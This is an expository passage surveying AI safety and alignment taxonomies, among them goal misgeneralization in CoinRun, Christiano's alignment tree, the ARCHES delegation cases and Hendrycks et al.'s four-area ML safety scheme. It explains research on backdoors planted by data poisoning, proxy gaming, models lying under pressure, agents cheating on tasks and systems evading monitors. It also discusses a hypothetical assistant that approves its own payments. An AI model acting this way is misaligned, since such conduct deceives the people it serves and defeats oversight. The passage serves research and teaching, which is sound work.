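Goal misgeneralization does not fit the three categories easily. It occurs when a system trained on a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions. The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In one test they made that wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach either the coin or the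 wall.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, testing an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that cycled randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

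This is a robustness problem by the formal test, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, making R and R* the same. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish it from a misspecified reward. They explain that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something nobody intended, like the boat on its single tile, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even on the reward it was trained on.

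Many researchers nevertheless call this misalignment, because the agent pursues a goal its designers do not hold. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the phenomenon as a specific form of robustness failure, but they also use the three levels to place it among alignment problems. A gap between the ideal and the design is "outer misalignment," and a gap between the design and the revealed objective, as in CoinRun, is "inner misalignment." By the wider definition attributed to Ortega and Maini, CoinRun would even be a specification problem, because the agent's behavior diverges from the intended goal.

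The case for separating goal misgeneralization from other robustness failures is that it can do more damage. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed the new bot and lost points at sphere after sphere, doing far worse than if it had moved at random.

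Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to separate these two kinds of failure. For a path τ through an environment, they compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is a device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization requires a low test reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small gridworld, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal pursuit for a system that went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for one that got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

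The agent with the spheres also weakens the claim that robustness problems correct themselves. It could observe its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice that it was going wrong, and it kept following the bot. Becoming more robust would have earned it more reward, but its training had ended and its behavior was not directed at reward. Leike and colleagues' argument for putting specification first therefore holds better for systems still learning from R than for trained systems in use.

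The remedies do not settle whether the CoinRun failure belongs under robustness or specification. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, a typical robustness method. Armstrong and colleagues had their system produce two candidate goals from unlabeled images of the new levels, then had a person choose between them, which is closer to specification. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm belongs to a company, Aligned AI, and the researchers' claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge rests on a single game.

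Whether the reward was "correct" also depends on what we count as the specification. The CoinRun reward function gives the right answer wherever the coin is, but the agent learned only from levels where going right also meant getting the coin. If the specification is what the designers conveyed through those levels, it was incomplete. Shah and colleagues call such feedback underspecified rather than incorrect.

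In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, even R* is unclear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape more than color, and the training reward didn't specify which mattered more.

With language models, researchers may not know what reward the model was trained on. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If raters had seen few harmful requests in training, the model may have learned to be informative in all cases, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself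 was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization.

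## What follows from making alignment one branch of making AI go well?

DeepMind's categories start from an AI system and sort the ways it can fail. In a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Paul Christiano started from the outcome instead. He asked what has to happen for AI to go well, and split the answer into smaller problems until he reached his own research. He published the slides in *AI alignment landscape* (2019).

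His tree has "make AI go well" at the top and three branches below it. One branch is making AI intent aligned, so that it tries to do what its operator wants, and another is making it competent enough to succeed. The third is coping with AI's impacts, which covers most of what other people call AI policy or governance. The top goal is wider than safety, because harmless but useless AI would not meet it.

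### Down the alignment branch

Christiano divides the alignment branch several more times, following the part that leads to his own work.

| Problem | How Christiano divides it | The part he follows |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI aligned | Pay the alignment tax, or reduce it | Reduce it |
| Reduce the tax | Improve algorithms that are easy to align, or make existing ones alignable | Make existing ones alignable |
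| Make algorithms alignable | Planning, deduction, learning | Learning |
| Align learning | Outer alignment, inner alignment | Outer alignment |
| Outer alignment | Learn from a teacher, or go beyond the teacher | Go beyond the teacher |
| Go beyond the teacher | Extrapolate, infer people's real preferences, or build a better teacher | Build a better teacher |

The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the term, markovial and Dakara count money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system. If it is so high that alignment destroys all of a system's performance, people must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. In practice, markovial and Dakara expect the tax to fall somewhere in between.

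A developer will use the aligned system only when the alignment tax is no more than the most the developer would accept. Researchers can lower the tax, and policymakers and companies can raise the amount developers would accept, for example by agreeing that everyone will accept the tax.

Governance work therefore appears in two places in the tree. Some of it helps developers pay the tax, and some helps society cope with AI's impacts. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research at the time, noted this in a comment on the post, using the example of the concern over publishing GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. He thought this concern had helped researchers develop detectors for machine-written text, which he put under paying the tax, and coordinate on when not to release models, which he put under coping. The opposite assignment seems at least as natural, because a detector helps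 people live with a model already in use and holding a model back requires its developer to give something up.

The tree splits the alignment of learning systems into outer alignment (the right objective) and inner alignment (a trained system that pursues it). In his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah explains the difference by imagining a search through programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search first finds rules of thumb, such as starting in the center, and eventually finds a program that looks ahead and picks the best move. That program is itself searching for something, and if it is looking for three in a row, it may play tic-tac-toe perfectly but lose badly at Connect Four, which requires four. The CoinRun agent's goal failed in new conditions in much the same way.

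The main remedy Shah describes for inner misalignment is adversarial training. An adversary, which may be another AI system or a team of people and AI, looks for situations where the system behaves badly or pursues the wrong objective, and the trainers then penalize that behavior. A more ambitious remedy is verification, or proving that the system will reliably pursue its specification. Shah was unsure whether this was possible.

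Outer alignment is easier when a person can demonstrate the task or judge the results. But a system that learns this way cannot find good behavior that its teacher would not recognize. Shah contrasts such a system with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that no human would have made. AlphaGo could find the move because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, but most of what people want from AI has no such scoring rule.

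Christiano spent most of his time on amplification, a way of building a better teacher. A person splits a hard question into easier parts, AI systems answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Researchers train a new system to produce the combined answer directly, then let the person consult copies of it on harder questions. This works only if people can split hard questions into parts whose answers combine into a solution. In a related method called debate, AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate helps only if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

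### Why competence is a separate branch

Christiano's example of a mistake an aligned system can make is an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. Suppose a second assistant knows that the user prefers oranges but is trying to move as much of the user's money as possible to one shop. It buys oranges there for a while, because a satisfied user keeps the account open. Once it learns to approve its own payments, it orders whatever costs the most.

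A remark about oranges would correct the first assistant but not change the second, which made no mistake about the user's tastes. Greater ability would make the first more useful and the second more dangerous. In conversation with Filan, Christiano made a similar point about an AI system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The future would be some compromise between the two, and the more competent the system, the worse the compromise would be for people.

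Competence is an awkward category for safety research. Jack Koch, who redrew Christiano's tree in late 2020, argued that work on competence may increase the risk of human extinction more than it reduces it. He added that most AI research already aims to make systems more capable, so extra effort there would make less difference. Christiano needs a branch for making AI better at its work because his goal is for AI to go well, but that branch would be hard to justify if the goal were to avoid extinction.

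### Does reliability matter less once the motive is right?

Shah also noted that Christiano applies the tax to alignment but not to competence, and he broadly agreed. He thought the main technical problem for long-term safety was getting powerful systems to try to do what people want. He hoped such a system would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so the reliability of its abilities would matter less. But he thought techniques such as verification, transparency and adversarial training might still be needed to make the alignment itself reliable.

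The argument depends on the system being able to detect when it should check with a person. The hospital system that misjudges a new disease detects nothing unusual about the patient, so it does not ask a doctor. A self-driving car may not have time to ask anyone. Wei Dai, another contributor to the same online discussions, raised a deeper problem in an exchange with Shah. Whether an action is "high-impact" or "irreversible" depends on what people value, so a system that has little information about their values may not recognize the actions it should ask about.

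Shah's claim is more plausible for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A system that is about to redesign a country's power supply has more time to ask than a car does, and more reason to suspect it should. But good motives aren't a complete defense. Shah and Christiano both acknowledge that an aligned system might build an unaligned successor by mistake. Shah was also less optimistic about whether a well-meaning system could protect people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, because this takes great skill and the system can't wait until it has improved. He thought this problem was further away and so less urgent.

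Wei Dai also objected to the classification because he thought that moving such problems out of "alignment" and into "competence" implied that they mattered less. Christiano partly agreed. He said he should not have given their lower urgency as a reason for his narrow definition, because it was bad to use a definition to set priorities. He still wanted separate names for the problems so that people could compare them.

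Shah's exception for alignment itself also covers a good deal of robustness research. In the DeepMind experiment with colored spheres, getting stuck would be a failure of competence in Christiano's tree, and skillfully following the wrong bot would be a failure of inner alignment. A researcher might use the same methods against either. Shah called robustness to changed conditions particularly important for inner alignment. He also said in his talk that work on safe exploration, adversarial examples and uncertainty seemed relevant to alignment, but that he could not tell where it belonged in his diagram.

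Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had a different reason to rank reliability research low. He assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so faster research brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities. If they release a system once its reliability plus its speed reaches a fixed total, better reliability research will make released systems more reliable, though also slower. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions enough that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. His model seems to fit better where a regulator sets a fixed standard than where a company can accept more errors in exchange for speed.

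### Koch's map

Koch called his version of the tree only marginally different from Christiano's. He added a branch for deconfusion research, MIRI's term for making concepts clear enough that people can discuss a problem sensibly. This branch includes work on what it means for a system to have a goal. Such work doesn't produce an aligned system by itself, but researchers need it before they can say what they are trying to build.

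Koch also changed the part about inner alignment, following a distinction by the researcher Evan Hubinger. He used "objective robustness" for the general problem of keeping a trained system on its intended objective, and "inner alignment" only for systems that run their own search, like the tic-tac-toe program that looks ahead. In these terms, the CoinRun agent failed at objective robustness, but it failed at inner alignment only if it was searching for ways to reach a goal.

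His largest change was to put alignment under delegation, which means handing a task to one or more AI systems. The idea came from Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Koch had praised in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). He found it unclear what it would mean for many AI systems to be "aligned" with many people. He had a better idea of what successful delegation would look like, because groups of people already delegate to other groups, for example through organizations.

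Delegation and alignment don't fit neatly inside one another, though. As Koch pointed out, delegation is a task, while alignment is a property of a system. Successful delegation also requires competence, since an aligned but incompetent system will disappoint whoever delegates to it. Koch nevertheless kept competence as a separate branch, so delegation and competence overlap in his map.

### Four cases of delegation

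Critch and David Krueger wrote ARCHES about existential safety, by which they meant preventing human extinction. They were especially concerned with prepotent AI, their term for technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. They thought most such changes would leave the planet unfit for humans, because humans need particular temperatures, air and food, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars.

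One taxonomy divides delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, with the number of people listed first. An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

| Case | Hospital example | Research directions in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A hospital uses one system to rank its patients | 12 |
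| Single/multi | The hospital adds separate systems for beds, staff and ambulances | 8 |
| Multi/single | Five hospitals share one system that assigns patients among them | 5 |
| Multi/multi | Each of the five hospitals runs its own system | 4 |

Research on any of these cases could help people understand an AI system, give it instructions, or keep control of it when understanding and instruction fail. Keeping control includes shutting a system down, which DeepMind's 2018 scheme placed under assurance.

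Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case. They argued, in what they called the multiplicity thesis, that this case would not last long. Once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own.

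The hospital example shows why solving the single/single case may not be enough. Suppose each hospital wants to protect its budget, so its system sends expensive patients elsewhere whenever it can. Every system does what its operator wants, but the sickest patients are driven from one emergency department to another. Aligning each system more closely with its own hospital would only make it better at turning patients away.

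Critch and Krueger's real example is the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which arose from trading algorithms used by competing owners. They also imagine two groups of developers. One releases a system that lacks some crucial ability, and the other publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable system on its own.

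They also argued for optimism on the grounds that people have coordinated on dangerous technology before. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On this view, institutions could learn to manage powerful AI systems after researchers have solved the single/single case. The pessimistic view is that the systems would change the world faster than institutions could respond. The ozone treaty supports optimism only if society again has years between discovering a danger and suffering its worst effects, but the flash crash happened within a single day.

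Neither example shows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view would prove right. They instead made the value judgment that it is wise to work out the technical problems of the multi/multi case before society urgently needs the solutions. Critch has since gone further. One segment of the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* is titled "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities." Externalities are harms to people outside a transaction. He later wrote that the largest share of his estimate of existential failure came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

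### Who should handle the other cases?

Shah replied to this line of argument in December 2020, in feedback on Koch's map. He made four points:

1. Aligning one system with one person does not guarantee that AI goes well, and ARCHES identifies real problems that would remain.
2. Single/single alignment is still a good subject for technical research because it is well defined and researchers can work on it in advance, without predicting what governments will do.
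3. A solution would help in the other cases. Someone who wants several parties to receive fair treatment could build a system that aims at the human conception of fairness.
4. Governments, courts, police and antitrust law seem better suited than technical research to whatever problems remain.

Shah added that most of these remaining problems belong in the branch of Christiano's tree for coping with the impacts of AI. He supported work on them but thought his own skills were more useful in technical research. He expected Critch to disagree most with the fourth point and wasn't sure why.

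Critch's exchange with Christiano suggests an answer. Critch expected events to move too fast for people to monitor, so society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He also thought that giving every user a loyal AI system could speed up a harmful trend as easily as a good one. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by making them transparent and easy for outsiders to recognize as beneficial and fair. He did not think all multi-agent research would help. In subjective scores from 2020, he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, compared with 1 for learning people's preferences, a standard alignment topic.

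Christiano agreed that serious problems would remain after alignment. He ranked improving the relevant institutions among the most important work anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people for it. He also thought aligned systems could help, for instance by negotiating or drafting agreements. He later told Filan that AI would speed up change so much that things would be all right only if AI systems looked out for human interests throughout the transition.

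This is a good argument for solving the single/single case early, but it doesn't show that solving it would be enough. Shah's fairness example assumes that the people giving the orders want to be fair. The five hospitals might each prefer to protect their budgets, and their aligned systems would help them do it. A regulator could fix that by requiring hospitals to accept emergency patients, which supports Shah's fourth point. But the regulator would need time to act and a way to find out what the systems were doing, which technical researchers could provide by making the systems' decisions easier for outsiders to inspect. In Christiano's tree, that work could go under coping with impacts even though its methods come from alignment research.

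## Why did the 2021 ML safety scheme put alignment beside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety?

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt organized their 2021 scheme around hazards, meaning anything with the potential to cause harm, whereas Christiano's tree starts from a good outcome and works back to what it requires. The scheme puts alignment beside the other three areas because each is a different kind of defense against hazards. Robustness aims to help ML systems withstand hazards, and monitoring aims to help people identify them before they do damage. Alignment aims to make the model itself less hazardous, and systemic safety aims to do the same for its surroundings.

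Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2021 scheme and the 2016 accident list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes its scheme as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, written with five years of hindsight. According to the paper, robustness and some of alignment extend themes from 2016. The scheme keeps to problems that remained unsolved, adds some that came with recent progress, such as the unexpected abilities of very large models, and widens the scope to the setting in which people use ML. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings, but the paper still recommends cautious agents and ways to check claims that people would struggle to verify.

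### The areas around alignment

Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call the rare events black swans and tail risks, and they want benchmarks of extreme situations, some simulated, that show where a system breaks. The hospital's ranking system, for example, might be tested on a simulated chemical spill that brings in 200 patients with the same odd symptoms. Research on attacks had focused on image changes too small for a person to notice. Real attackers have no reason to be so subtle, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for defenses against visible attacks and kinds of attack the designers did not foresee.

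Monitoring includes anomaly detection and "representative outputs". Anomaly detection means noticing inputs or behavior unlike anything seen before, and a good detector could help people decide when to stop an agent. Outputs are representative when they accurately convey a model's confidence and beliefs. One research direction is software that checks claims a person could not verify in a reasonable time.

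The third part is hidden functions, which may appear by themselves or be planted by an attacker. An attacker could upload a few poisoned images to Flickr or code snippets to GitHub and wait for a company to collect them as training data. A model trained on them would contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Developers often build many products on one large model, so a single backdoor could spread widely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest contests in which researchers play both attackers and auditors.

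Other functions surprise even a model's designers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had specifically taught it to. After one image generator was released, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes a regularly updated set of tests to screen models for hazardous abilities, such as running malicious code that a user supplies.

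In systemic safety, ML is mainly a tool for protecting the setting in which ML systems operate. These systems run alongside ordinary software, and an intruder who breaks into that software may gain control of them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want ML that repairs insecure code as well as flagging it. They also want ML to help leaders make better decisions, citing the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe several times even though nuclear weapons were a dependable technology. A forecasting system might help in such a crisis, and researchers could test one on pivotal past events by giving it only data from before each event. Hendrycks and colleagues call this approach speculative and warn that officials might rely on the forecasts too much or take more risks because of them.

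Systemic safety covers less than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues consider policy and governance integral to safe deployment, but they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers, so they limited the area to experiments those readers could run. Christiano's branch for coping with AI's impacts is much broader.

### Four problems with objectives

Most technologies are tools without goals of their own, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect future ML systems to be more like agents, which someone will have to give objectives. The first difficulty Hendrycks and colleagues discuss is social, because a company that does not solely pursue the public interest may set those objectives. Companies have lied to customers about cigarettes and cut corners on safety. Even if every company paid for the harm it did to others, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, the economy would still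 roughly maximize material wealth, and beyond a certain point more wealth does not reliably bring more happiness.

They then suppose that society has chosen ideal goals and ask what could still go wrong technically. They find four problems.

Objectives are hard to specify. A video site can easily measure clicks and watch time, so it tends to optimize those, although they often work against its users' wellbeing. Researchers in value learning try to find better approximations of what people care about. One project would be to build a model that classifies situations as morally clear-cut or highly contentious.

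Objectives are also hard to optimize, even when they are stated well. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, and a system that improves by small steps may settle on quick pleasures and never find anything better. To avoid this, it would have to optimize over long periods, which gives its designers fewer chances to test and correct it. Knowledge of values doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* points out that sociopaths understand morality without being inclined to follow it. A system that breaks its objective into smaller goals may also end up serving those goals instead of the objective. Researchers could test what an agent really favors by putting it in realistic moral quandaries and recording the tradeoffs it makes.

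The third problem is that the proxies people use for their objectives are brittle. In a much-told story, a governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This is proxy gaming, which closely resembles reward hacking in the 2016 list. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for researchers to search learned reward functions regularly for loopholes.

A proxy can also fail because people's values change. In recent decades people have had to decide whether scientists may infect volunteers and how to distribute vaccines fairly, and they may soon have to decide what to do if many humans prefer the company of chatbots. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls work on such questions "value clarification". It suggests building systems that reason about ethics at an expert level, starting with one that scores highly in the philosophy olympiad.

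The last problem is unintended consequences, where a system pursues its proxy without gaming it but still produces results nobody intended. For example, some websites maximized clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and addicted many of their users. The remedies resemble those for side effects in the 2016 list, such as designing agents to prefer easily reversible actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. This problem also includes unplanned goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking.

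The problems grouped under alignment are hard to separate. Click counts, for example, illustrate both the difficulty of specifying an objective and the danger of unintended consequences.

### The risk formula and the Swiss cheese

A footnote in the paper's appendix gives the reasoning behind the four areas in the form of a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × its harmful effect

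"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" illustrates its scheme with a wet floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor, which makes the hazard less common. Monitoring is like a warning sign, which reduces people's exposure if they heed it. Robustness is like the lower vulnerability of young adults, who are less likely than old people to be badly hurt by a fall. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, though a tile that isn't slippery when wet would work as one.

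The scheme has four areas for the formula's three factors because alignment and systemic safety both act on the hazard. They differ only in whether the hazard lies in the model or in its surroundings. The scheme therefore sorts defenses by how they work and by where the hazard comes from.

Suppose the hospital's system puts 200 patients a year too far down the queue because it favors quick cases. Staff miss half of these errors, and one in ten of the patients affected by a missed error is seriously harmed. The risk is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 seriously harmed patients a year. A better objective that halved the number of errors would reduce this to 5. An alarm that halved the share staff miss would do the same, as would a rule that doctors re-examine everyone after an hour, if it halved the share of affected patients who are seriously harmed. All three measures together would reduce the figure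 to 1.25.

The re-examination rule makes the hospital robust without making the model any more robust. The footnote uses the term just as loosely, applying it to a person on a wet floor, whereas the main text is about models that cope with strange inputs.

Multiplying assumes that changing one factor doesn't change the others, which is often false. Suppose the alarm halves the number of unnoticed errors from 100 to 50 but recognizes only familiar diseases. It might then prevent only one of the ten injuries that would have occurred, leaving nine. The formula gives nine only if we also raise the last factor from 0.1 to 0.18, and we could do that only if we already knew which patients the alarm would miss. The argument for using several defenses also assumes that none is perfect, since a single perfect defense would reduce its factor to zero and remove the risk completely.

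Hendrycks and colleagues make that case with a picture of Swiss cheese, which safety engineers often use to explain accidents. They call their picture highly simplified. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If each of four layers misses one hazard in ten, and the misses are unrelated, one hazard in 10,000 gets past them all. If every layer misses the same hazards, one in ten still gets through.

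The appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists five abstract kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (dangers that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine), long tails, and adversaries and deception. It rates adversarial robustness as helping with two of these and anomaly detection as helping with all five. The four areas are therefore different ways of dealing with the same hazards, so a problem can need more than one of them.

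### Changes in wording

Hendrycks and colleagues posted the paper in September 2021 and then revised it, changing two of the one-line definitions. The wording matters more than usual because grant programs and courses later used the scheme.

| Area | First version | Intermediate wording | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding hazards | Withstanding hazards | Withstanding hazards |
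| Monitoring | Identifying hazards | Identifying hazards | Identifying hazards |
| Alignment | Steering ML systems | Steering ML systems | Reducing inherent model hazards |
| External safety, then systemic safety | Reducing risks to how ML systems are handled | Reducing deployment hazards | Reducing systemic hazards |

The intermediate wording is still on *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the research page of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The page uses the new name for the fourth area but the old definition of alignment, so the two changes probably came at different times.

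The fourth area was first called "external safety", which defined it only as whatever lay outside the model. The new name, "systemic safety", implies that the model and its surroundings are parts of one larger system that can fail as a whole. It also leaves more room for new topics. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mentions tools for regulators and ML that helps people cooperate as possible additions, and the ML Safety website for researchers now lists cooperative AI as a subtopic of systemic safety.

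The definition of alignment changed more. Steering a system means getting it to go where you want, which is close to what most people mean by alignment. "Reducing inherent model hazards" makes alignment a defense, so all four areas are now defined by how they address hazards. This is tidier, but the definition no longer mentions goals. A model that can explain how to build a bomb seems inherently hazardous whatever its goals are. Yet the paper discusses such abilities under monitoring, along with the work of making a model forget them. The caption to the paper's alignment figure still uses the older idea that alignment research aims to create and safely optimize ML objectives.

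Two of the alignment problems, value learning and value clarification, fit the new definition badly. In another table, Hendrycks and colleagues mark the problems where research reduces the risk that a near-term ML system will operate unreliably, and they leave these two unmarked. Both are worth researching because they help organizations or society choose better goals, but that has little to do with hazards inside today's models.

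### Problems in two places

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes using robustness and monitoring to address proxy gaming, an alignment problem. If one neural network scores another's behavior, the second can raise its score by finding errors in the first, much as an attacker finds an image that a classifier misreads. The scoring network therefore needs adversarial robustness.

The scheme includes monitoring because human approval is a proxy, and an agent can win it by deceiving people. An anomaly detector might detect deception that people miss. Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety follow this approach in CheatBench, released in September 2026. They give agents hard assignments and opportunities to cheat, such as hidden answers or another agent's work to copy, and then examine the agents' actions for attempts to do so.

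Honesty has moved between areas. The 2021 paper puts it under monitoring, presumably because people monitoring a system rely on its answers. On ML Safety, honesty is under alignment, with power aversion, value learning and machine ethics. Both placements make sense, since a tendency to lie is a fault in the model and also hides its other faults.

Later evidence slightly favors the website's choice. In March 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that measures a language model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. According to the Center for AI Safety, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and many leading models of the time lied when pressured. This suggests that dishonesty comes more from a model's inclinations, which alignment research tries to change, than from ignorance. Dishonesty caused mainly by ignorance would have decreased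 as the models learned more.

Goal misgeneralization, as seen in the CoinRun agent, also fits under both robustness and alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues give as a reason to work on robustness that rare events could make a system with aligned objectives "misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals." Under alignment, they warn that the objective a system pursues may not be the one its designers wrote down.

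### From problems to papers

A year later, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to how AI research might reduce existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The guide keeps the vocabulary of hazards and systems safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika complain that much safety research aims to reduce existential risk without any grounded discussion of what risk is, and they borrow concepts from established risk analysis to supply one.

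The 2021 scheme lists problems that need research, and a paper on any of them counts as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead want researchers to ask what each paper would do for the safety of future systems, and they offer a form for this called an X-Risk Sheet. A paper on anomaly detection might belong under monitoring and still do little to reduce existential risk.

They also treat the balance between safety and general capabilities as central. The Center for AI Safety applies a strict version of this idea to its own work and avoids research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable overall. This rule applies to all four areas. Suppose a larger model ranks the hospital's rare cases more accurately and also better predicts what the doctors would consider fair. It has improved in robustness and value learning, but under the Center's rule neither improvement would justify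 building it as safety research. The rule would also exclude most of the competence branch of Christiano's tree, a branch that Jack Koch had doubted for similar reasons.

One difficulty in applying the rule is judging cause. When a new training method makes a model both safer and more capable, researchers have to decide whether the model is safer because it is more capable, and that may well be only part of the reason.

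### Is alignment only one of four?

Alignment is the largest of the four areas, with five of the twelve problems in the appendix tables. Monitoring has three, and robustness and systemic safety have two each. The paper also rates each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Value learning, proxy gaming and all three monitoring problems received the top rating for importance. Value clarification and unintended consequences received the lowest rating for tractability, which suggests that the authors expected little from a large research effort on them at the time.

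*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues for working on all four areas because success in one would still leave other dangers. Alignment is necessary because a system with bad objectives may be unsafe by itself. But a system with good objectives can still go wrong when it meets an event unlike anything in its training. Somebody can also attack it or take over the computer it runs on. It may have abilities that nobody has noticed, and people may put those abilities to malicious use. Leaders may also use a perfectly reliable system badly, as in the paper's Cold War example.

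This shows that alignment in the scheme's sense isn't sufficient, but not that the four defenses are equally important. There is good reason to think alignment differs from the rest. A broken anomaly detector only lets existing hazards through, while a capable system with the wrong goals may have a reason to get around the other defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for evading inspection. In one experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when a monitor was observing them and to "play dead" until it had finished. Volkswagen designed cars to cheat on emissions tests. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an AI system that plans well and gains by deceiving people could be good at hiding the deception from its monitors.

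In the Swiss cheese picture, a system that can plan around its safeguards searches for the holes. In the formula, worse alignment makes the hazard more prevalent and also increases exposure to it, because the system defeats the monitors. Putting alignment beside the other areas therefore understates its importance for such systems. This matters much less for the hospital's ranking program, which favors quick cases but has no information about being checked.

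The best reason not to rely on alignment alone is that a badly aligned system might pass for a good one. Developers then couldn't tell from its ordinary behavior whether their alignment work had succeeded, so they would need monitoring to find out. Even perfect alignment would not keep an intruder from changing the system's objective, which is why *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also calls for better cybersecurity.

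Hendrycks and colleagues offer the ratings as a rough sketch for people choosing what to work on, so the ratings don't determine how much effort alignment deserves. The researchers add that newcomers may do better on popular problems with clear next steps than on neglected ones where nobody knows how to begin. They also warn that if everyone followed the same advice, the neglected problems would suddenly be overcrowded.

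## How do surveys of language model safety and alignment draw the lines?

The 2021 scheme covered machine learning as a whole. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, raise problems that earlier lists do not discuss. They describe 18 such problems and pose more than 200 research questions about them. The paper's more than 40 contributors include David Krueger, who had co-written ARCHES.

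### Eighteen gaps in knowledge

Anwar and colleagues use "alignment" in Christiano's narrow sense and, for simplicity, count only the developer's intentions, not the user's. They call a system safe "to the extent it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms." They use "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned.

A system can be aligned or safe without being both. Suppose the company that built the hospital's ranking system wants it to keep expensive scanners busy. If the system tries to do this and a heart attack goes untreated while other patients are scanned, it is aligned with its developer but unsafe. A misaligned system could be fairly safe if nobody acts on its rankings.

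The survey groups the 18 challenges by the kind of work they call for.

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding of LLMs | How models learn from their prompts; what they can do; what changes with scale; how they reason; risks from models that act as agents; safety among many agents; trade-offs between safety and performance |
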